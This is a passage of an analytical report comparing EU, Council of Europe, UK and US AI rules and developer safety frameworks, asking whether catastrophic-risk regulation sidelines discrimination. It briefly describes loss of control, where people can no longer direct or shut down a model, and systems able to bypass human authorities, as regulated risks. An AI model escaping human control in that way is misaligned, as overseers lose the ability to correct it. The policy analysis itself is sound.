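The chairs gave two reasons for the change in the third draft. One was that other rules dealt with the optional risks better, including the Act's own chapters on AI systems, EU data protection law, and the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which regulate large online companies. The other was the wording of the law. They wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Act's provisions had principally guided them on what belonged in the code. When they published the final text, the chairs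 of the safety chapter called the link to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the definition of systemic risk.

The longest reply is CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It accuses the chairs of applying two tests to discrimination. The model must be powerful enough to fall under the rules on systemic risk, and the risk must come from what sets that model apart. CDT thinks the first test should be enough, because a bias in a model that hundreds of companies build on will reach far more people than the same bias in one company's software. It adds that developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the third draft, a developer could therefore have to report a harm that it was never required to look for.

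The wording alone favors the chairs' reading, since the definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Still, a reading under which discrimination almost never qualifies is hard to reconcile with the recital that mentions discrimination. CDT also offers evidence that discrimination can meet the definition, citing research that found larger language models could become more prejudiced against African American English even as they got better at understanding it. If that holds for current models, at least some bias grows with capability. But a risk that grows with capability may still exist in weaker models, so the finding doesn't fully rebut the chairs' argument.

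CDT's appeal to international practice is weaker. CDT says the third draft departed from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counted privacy among systemic risks. But that report did not use "systemic" in the Act's sense, and it put bias in a different category.

The dispute over other laws matters more to people who suffer discrimination. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. That leaves mostly data protection law and the AI Act's high-risk rules. CDT argues that the high-risk rules won't address bias that comes from the underlying model, because they cover only risks that the maker of the finished system can reduce through its design or by providing technical information. This seems too pessimistic,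 because a company that sells hiring software can remove names from applications before the model reads them, compare the results for different groups, or switch to another model.

To do this well, though, the company needs to know how the developer built and tested the model. CDT points out that the third draft told developers to document how they had looked for bias in their data, but did not tell them to share this with the companies building on their models. Hugging Face, which works with both developers and users of models, objected in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that many developers would no longer have to tell these companies what was in their training data, which could have helped with testing a model in a new setting. The third draft thus left more of the work to the makers of finished products while giving them less information.

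Other groups described the change in stronger terms. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) includes a joint letter to the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, objecting to "downgrading" fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material to voluntary measures in an appendix. CAIDP, a research and advocacy organisation that had taken part in the drafting, said the text moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". "Voluntary" slightly overstates the change, since developers still had to consider these risks where they were foreseeable, but in practice they could decide that none of them needed a full assessment.

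Meta refused to sign the final code, complaining that it went beyond what the Act required. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains all the rules on systemic risk and is the part of the code aimed most directly at catastrophe. It rejected the parts on transparency and copyright.

### One developer's route through the final code

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. A company that has signed the code and is about to release such a model must confirm a framework that explains how it will decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the release.

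Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must then assess four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are:

- **Weapons:** the model helps people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large and sophisticated cyberattacks possible.
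- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of the four risks, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well. If a risk is unacceptable with a margin for error included, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The company decides what counts as acceptable but must justify the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

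Now suppose the company's testers find that the model ranks job applications with Turkish-sounding names below otherwise identical ones with German-sounding names. The company can't ignore this finding, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw upon when it lists possible risks. It then checks whether the risk has the three characteristics in the Act's definition. If thousands of recruiters will use products built on the model, the bias could easily have a significant impact and spread widely. But if older and smaller models rank the names the same way, the company can conclude that the bias isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities and end the assessment.

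As a result, the more common a bias is among ordinary models, the easier it is to leave out of the full assessment. A bias that only the newest models have, perhaps because they can guess an applicant's origin from subtle features of writing, is more likely to be included. If it were included, the company would have to analyse it like the four listed risks and could not release the model until the risk was acceptable.

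CDT's arguments about reach and model size have a place in the final code, which mentions risks that grow with a model's reach or capabilities. But the code treats these characteristics as only "contributing", while being specific to high-impact capabilities is "essential". The chairs decided in advance that the four listed risks meet this essential criterion, whereas each company decides whether discrimination meets it for its own model. The AI Office will receive a report on how the company assessed its risks and can challenge the company's decision.

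Signatories to the code also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed from scientific data. This supports the case for acting on loss of control, where the evidence is incomplete, but adds little to the case for acting on a bias that testers have already measured but the company doesn't class as systemic.

Whether this ranks one harm above another depends on whether one looks at the code or the whole Act. Catastrophic risk clearly has priority in the code. The chairs wanted to keep it that way, and asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for between 5 and 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years. The Act as a whole has separate rules on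 discrimination, which place duties on far more companies. The chairs' division of labour made sense as long as both sets of rules were working.

### Why the duties on high-risk uses come later

Under the original timetable, the main high-risk duties and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were both due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus, gave them different start dates.

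| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on uses such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for general-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025 |
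| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, it would have to work out for itself what counts as sufficiently representative training data or adequate human oversight, and might have to redo the work when the standard appeared. Several governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would check compliance. Supporters added that rules that were more predictable and cheaper to follow would help European companies compete.

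Digital rights groups replied that the delay would harm people who apply for jobs and loans. For sixteen more months, employers can buy hiring software that the Act does not yet require anyone to check for bias. The groups also feared that postponing the rules once would encourage companies to ask for further delays or weaker duties. The delay would save money only for companies that had not prepared on time.

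The late standards explain much of the difference between the two tracks. General-purpose models had no finished standards either, but they had the code of practice, which its first draft described as a bridge until standards were ready. Nobody had written a similar code for high-risk uses. Writing one would have been a much larger task, because a hospital, a bank and a police force use different systems and can discriminate in different ways, while the code's safety chapter was for a handful of developers.

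The content of the Omnibus also suggests that lawmakers didn't simply put catastrophe first. They postponed safety duties on machinery and medical devices along with duties on bias, and they added bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which are present harms. Business pressure is more likely to have contributed. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Lawmakers later postponed only the high-risk duties. But the rules on general-purpose models were already in force by then and applied to far fewer European companies, so this choice doesn't prove that lawmakers ranked one harm above another.

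The delay still weakens the chairs' reason for moving discrimination off the compulsory list. In March 2025 they said the AI Act's chapters on AI systems were a better place for it, but those chapters will now apply to hiring and credit only from December 2027. Until then, a developer must assess whether its model could escape human control, but the Act will not usually require the developer or the maker of hiring software to assess whether that model favours applicants with certain names.

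Older laws fill part of this gap. Employers in the EU may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or disability, whatever software they use, and data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. But these laws mostly help people who suspect something went wrong and can find evidence of it. The high-risk duties are meant to make companies look for bias before anyone loses a job because of it.

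### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty that starts from people's rights rather than the capabilities of models. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It was not in force by the end of 2025 because too few had done so.

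Governments that join the treaty must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty's general principles include equality and non-discrimination, and governments must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Nobody has to show that a bias is specific to advanced models. The question would be whether the system violated someone's rights, both for a simple risk score like COMPAS and for a chatbot.

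The convention has no separate rules for catastrophic risk and doesn't mention loss of control. It could still cover some catastrophic risks, since a disaster that killed many people would violate their right to life. Governments must take account of the severity and probability of effects on human rights, the same two factors as in the AI Act. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they would have to decide for themselves which tests a dangerous model should pass.

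The treaty's weakness on present harms is that it gives governments a lot of freedom in how they regulate private companies. Its duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty therefore covers a court that uses a biased risk score, while protection from a private employer's hiring software depends more on national law. The treaty also leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, which limits its effect on some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

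## Which harms do United States and United Kingdom rules address?

The United Kingdom and the United States have signed the Council of Europe's convention but not ratified it, and neither has a general AI law like the EU's. Both have older anti-discrimination laws that bind employers and lenders whether a person or a program makes the decision. Neither had a comparable law on catastrophic risk from AI when the warnings of 2023 began. In response, the British government created an institute and some American states passed statutes.

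### Why the British institute dropped bias

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists what the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

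Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a statement to Parliament, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities its staff had always had. This was only partly true, because bias had been within the institute's remit, even if security may always have taken up most of its time. According to eWeek, its stated goal when it opened in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, and Fortune (2025) noted that it had looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped.

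The remit still included loss of control, despite the emphasis on crime. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that bias was a matter for his own department, which ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge to support ways of reducing bias and discrimination. The department also worked on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that systems are safe and do what they should.

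### Who handles discrimination in Britain

Neither of Kyle's two programmes can order a company to do anything. Someone rejected for a job by biased software has to rely on the Equality Act, which covers employers and service providers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the act in Great Britain. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the commission's budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over ten years (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the same hearing that it employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

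The data protection regulator's work partly overlaps with the equality commission's, because most decisions about people use personal data. But neither can refuse to approve an AI product before release. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none is dedicated to it.

As an example of what can go wrong, Stephenson described the tax authority's use of travel data to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases she cited, the person had not left for good. Some had flown to the Republic of Ireland and come home over the land border, where nobody recorded their return. In the terms of the COMPAS dispute, the precision was 37%, and the errors fell partly on people whose usual route home was missing from the data.

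The United Kingdom spends far more on catastrophic AI risk than on AI bias. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American counterpart of the AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The British institute therefore receives about $80 million, more than three times the equality commission's budget for all its work, of which AI is a small part. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £165 million for protection against biological threats linked to AI.

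These figures support the view that Britain spends more on catastrophic risk, but they don't show that the money was diverted from work on discrimination. The freeze on the commission's budget began in 2012, eleven years before the institute was founded. Testing advanced models also requires expensive computing power, while discrimination cases mostly require lawyers. On the other hand, the British institute has no legal powers, so developers can refuse to let it test their models, while employers must comply with the Equality Act.

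### The call for a British AI bill

The only AI law the UK government had promised would have applied to developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", according to the July 2024 pledge quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, the government described the scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would have left out most software that people already complain about. No bill followed, and Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the government's programme for the parliamentary session that began in May 2026 didn't include one either.

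On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a much broader law. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British law mostly applies once someone puts an AI system to use, which leaves responsibility with the user rather than the designer. The committee wants duties at every stage from design to use, advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and one independent regulator that can punish violations. It singled out the danger to minorities, including Black people, and the difficulty of challenging a decision when nobody has explained how a machine contributed to it.

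The committee's report also covers catastrophic risk, which it treats as a problem for the same bill as biased hiring programs. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the report recommends prohibiting the development of very powerful systems that may be able to evade human control. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, which would be given a legal basis.

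Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, has worked on both. That month he introduced a separate bill to ban artificial superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill's definition covers any AI system able to seriously damage British security because it can displace or bypass the relevant human authorities. The definition depends on what a system could do to a government, so it doesn't require a measure of intelligence. But a regulator would have to predict the damage before anyone had built the system. Bills that a single member introduces without government support rarely become law.

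Some witnesses and lawyers doubt that Britain needs such a broad law. The data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator covering every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to judge how hospitals and law firms use AI. Stephenson thought the first step was to give existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate.

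Ministers have since said much more about control than about discrimination. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good purposes. Discrimination is not one of the four. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and said control would top Britain's agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Meanwhile, the deadline for answering the human rights report had passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

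The unanswered report also contains the strictest proposals on catastrophic risk, and the government hadn't turned its warnings about control into law, so this isn't simply a case of one concern displacing the other. When ministers promised new protections against advanced AI in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A second parliamentary committee asked in November for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps that this committee found, including missing powers to inspect models and to halt unsafe training. Bias isn't among the ten, but inadequate routes to compensation are, and better ones would help people harmed by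 bias. Ministers have so far chosen neither the November proposal nor the September one. If they choose the November proposal over the September one, a law on catastrophe will clearly have taken the place of a law on present harms.

### American federal policy has cut back both concerns

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to guard against discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits, and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump ended both requirements when he revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

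Federal efforts against bias weakened further over the following months. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a group. Most biased software discriminates this way, because its makers rarely design it to consider race. In July his AI Action Plan instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. The framework's advice on "harmful bias" doesn't depend on the word "diversity", so it was unclear whether that advice would remain.

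The NIST framework is voluntary, but Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination offered legal protection to companies that followed it. The federal government could therefore have changed what counted as adequate care under the Colorado law by editing the framework.

The American AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The centre still covered catastrophic misuse, but loss of control fitted the description "demonstrable" less well because there was little direct evidence for it at the time. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, whose budget WSOC-TV put at about $10 million.

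The administration and its allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. Its opponents included civil rights groups and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called it too blunt. Senator Ted Cruz was still interested in a ban that autumn, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

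In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also called for a proposal to Congress that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety but not for discrimination or catastrophic risk. The argument for an override is that each state could otherwise impose different duties. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that bad ideas are spreading from state to state and adding to a patchwork of costly mandates.

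Trump's order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. This concern has some merit, because a law that required equal false alarm rates could make some predictions worse, as the invented example of groups A and B showed.

Colorado's law did not require AI systems to produce false results. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and it required companies to use reasonable care, not to achieve equal results. Correcting a bias can also make a system more accurate. If a lender's model refuses creditworthy minority applicants, those refusals are false results.

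The White House later partly reversed its position on catastrophic risk. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could look for racial bias as well as for signs that a model escapes its controls. The accord's effect on either concern depends on what the companies ask their auditors to examine.

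### Pairs of state laws

State legislatures have been far more active than Congress. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), they introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number. Almost 150 became law. They cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and AI systems that escape control.

California has rules on both catastrophic risk and discrimination. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers catastrophic risk, and regulations under the state's employment discrimination law cover automated decisions about workers and applicants. Illinois has also taken up both issues, with SB 315 on catastrophic risk and HB 3773 on discrimination at work. HB 3773 amends the state's Human Rights Act, according to AI Law Tracker.

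| | California's SB 53 | California's employment rules | Illinois's HB 3773 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving weapons, serious crime by an AI system or loss of control | Employment discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits | Employment discrimination by protected traits, including the use of zip codes as a substitute for them |
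| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Employers with five or more workers, and firms that act for them | Nearly all employers in the state |
| Duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Do not discriminate; keep records for four years | Do not discriminate; tell people when AI is used |
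| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation, at the suit of the attorney general | Damages; victims can sue | Damages; victims can sue |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

SB 53 defines harm so narrowly that it excludes even some large losses of life. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves over a year, their deaths would not count, because they did not come from a single incident and the chatbot did nothing on the law's list. A California law of October 2025 on companion chatbots covers some of the danger of suicide. A biased hiring program that rejected a million qualified people would not count under SB 53 either, but the employment rules would cover it.

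SB 53 works mainly by requiring disclosure before anything goes wrong. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking it, but the law does not set an acceptable level of risk. The employment rules in both states instead forbid a result and leave employers to decide how to avoid it. California's rules encourage bias testing by making the tests relevant evidence if a worker sues, but an employer can legally skip them.

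The penalties are not evidence that legislators took catastrophe more seriously than bias. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more. A class of rejected job applicants could claim more than $1 million from one employer. SB 53 gives victims of a catastrophe no new right to sue, so they have to rely on ordinary liability law.

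New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Employers must therefore look for discrimination in advance, which the California and Illinois rules do not require, but the rule applies to only one city and its fines start at a few hundred dollars.

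### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 Act would have done something similar statewide. Companies that used AI in important decisions about jobs, homes, loans or medical care would have had to assess its effects and run a programme to manage the risk of discrimination. The Act was widely seen as the most aggressive state AI law in the country, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*. AI companies objected soon after it passed, and so did Jared Polis, the governor who had signed it. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

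It never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces it from 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Before a decision | Assess the system's effects, manage the risk of discrimination, notify the person | Notify the person |
| After a refusal | Explain the decision and allow a challenge | Explain it within 30 days, correct wrong data, offer human review |
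| Small businesses | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Companies that follow the NIST framework | Legal protection | No special protection |

National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives people harmed by a system no new right to sue. Companies may get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

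Lawyers disagree about how much protection survived. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the new law is far from gutting the original, because companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination and may keep assessing their systems to protect themselves in court. Continued assessment seems plausible for a bank with a large legal department, but a smaller firm that no longer has to look for bias may well stop. Explaining a refusal also has limits as a way to find discrimination, because one rejected applicant can check whether her own data were right but can't see whether the program rejects Black applicants more often than white ones with the same qualifications.

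Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and perhaps ahead of its time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Polis said he wanted the minimum regulation that would achieve the best outcome. Companies' objections, a federal lawsuit and Trump's campaign against state AI laws added pressure. None of these reasons for replacing the first law involved choosing a bill on catastrophic risk instead.

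### Do catastrophe bills replace laws on everyday harms?

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review published the criticism that lawmakers pass industry-backed bills on catastrophic risk instead of addressing everyday harms. This applies to lawmaking the broader claim that a focus on catastrophe distracts from everyday harms.

The first part, about industry backing, is true of some companies and some bills. California's earlier attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 dropped those requirements and mostly required developers to publish and follow safety rules, which several of them already did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but Kiowa County Press reports that developers and industry groups opposed the bills in both California and New York.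 OpenAI has since changed its position, and in September 2026 it urged members of Congress to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Developers seem readier to support a catastrophe law when it requires little beyond what they already do, or when recent accidents make some law likely anyway.

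Of the almost 150 state AI laws of 2025, only California's and New York's were mainly about catastrophe, which is evidence against the second part of the claim, that such laws take the place of others. The Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* describes others on everyday matters, including a North Dakota law against stalking someone with an AI-powered robot and an Oregon law that stops AI agents from using titles such as "registered nurse".

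But these laws are narrow. A legislature could pass many of them without helping people whom a biased program rejects for loans. Broad laws on discrimination have fared worse, and the best evidence that catastrophic-risk laws displace them comes from California. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Labour unions backed the bill and business groups opposed it. Newsom objected that it would burden even harmless tools and pointed to new state privacy rules on automated decisions. Having just signed SB 53 may have made it easier for him to refuse SB 7, though his stated reasons would have applied either way.

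Comparing states that addressed catastrophic risk with states that did not is a better test of whether that work displaces rules on bias. Virginia had no law on catastrophic risk, and its governor vetoed a bill on AI discrimination in March 2025. Colorado weakened its AI discrimination law. Texas passed a general AI law in 2025 that forbids only intentional discrimination, which misses most biased software. California and Illinois addressed catastrophic risk and also have rules against discriminatory effects at work. They are Democratic states with strong employment laws, so their politics probably explain why they addressed both harms. Still, displacement would predict the opposite pattern, and business opposition to regulation is a simpler explanation for the failures in Virginia and Colorado.

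Politicians have also used present harms to argue against bills aimed at catastrophic risks. In 2024 several members of Congress from California wrote to oppose SB 1047, partly because it ignored problems such as discrimination and workplace displacement. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that this argument was "bad-faith whataboutism". The magazine concludes that the letter worked, but Newsom's veto message gave other reasons. He thought the bill would apply strict standards to the basic functions of large systems while overlooking smaller models that could be just as dangerous. The veto did not add any protection against discrimination.

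The charge of displacement may fit Congress better than the states. Senator Edward Markey has introduced bills on workers, children, health care and civil rights, and his office's *AI Accountability Agenda* presents them as a response to the harms AI poses today. But the bill with momentum in September 2026 was a safety bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) called it the only option with a chance before 2027. Markey's bills had little chance in a Republican Congress even without a rival bill, so their lack of progress is weak evidence of displacement. The evidence would be much clearer if Congress passed a law on catastrophic risk that also overrode state rules on discrimination, because applicants in Illinois or Colorado would then lose protection as a direct result of a safety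 law.

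## Which harms trigger action under AI developers' own rules?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, so a company can release a biased model without violating its framework if it never committed to withhold such models.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities require it to add safeguards or stop. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first framework to September 2023 and counts twelve by March 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI, note that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account.

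### From a capability to a halt

Under most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and sets a threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards or stop work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, each with two thresholds.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
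| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |
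| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, and add safeguards against the risk before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The framework calls for a halt at the Critical level and OpenAI only slowed down, but in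 August it had not yet concluded that Astra had reached that level. The required halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, Axios reported in August (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version.

### Why biased hiring doesn't qualify

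OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it poses meets five criteria. Suppose thousands of employers use hiring software built on one model, and the model ranks applicants with certain names below others who are equally qualified.

| Criterion | What OpenAI asks | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can someone identify a causal path to severe harm? | The path to lost jobs is clear, the path to severe harm less so |
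| Measurable | Can tests closely track the potential for that harm? | Probably passes, since testers can submit identical applications under different names |
| Severe | Could thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or could the damage reach hundreds of billions of dollars? | Probably fails |
| Net new | Was the outcome out of reach with the tools of 2021? | Probably fails, since employers and older software already discriminated |
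| Instantaneous or irremediable | Do people feel the severe harm at once, or is there no feasible remedy? | Probably fails, since the harm builds up over many decisions and the developer can correct the model |

The severity test is very hard to meet. If each wrongful rejection costs a job applicant $20,000, it takes 10 million rejections to reach $200 billion. Even that sum overstates the economic damage, because most of the jobs go to somebody else. The test also leaves out the insult of discrimination, since it covers only deaths, injuries and money.

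Whether discrimination by AI counts as new is more debatable. OpenAI treats an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost, or if people can now achieve it who couldn't before. The cybersecurity category relies on this definition, because part of the danger at the High level is that AI would increase the number of familiar attacks. Discrimination could also qualify because of its scale. An applicant rejected by one biased employer can try another, but if most employers in her field screen applications with the same model, she may be rejected everywhere for the same reason. This argument could help biased hiring meet the test of newness, but not the tests of severity and suddenness.

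The fifth criterion reflects the precautionary argument that some harms are irreversible. But a harm must meet all five criteria, so a slow, familiar harm stays off the list even if it affects a great many people.

OpenAI has excluded persuasion as well as discrimination, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, but Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's explanation unconvincing. The old Critical threshold described content that could make almost anyone act against their own interests, and he doubted that society could cope with that even if it knew in advance.

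OpenAI's own criteria had removed manipulation, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) presented the document as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Manipulation seems to have returned because the EU's code requires developers to assess it. Discrimination is not on the code's compulsory list, so the code gave OpenAI no similar reason to cover it.

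### NVIDIA and Cohere

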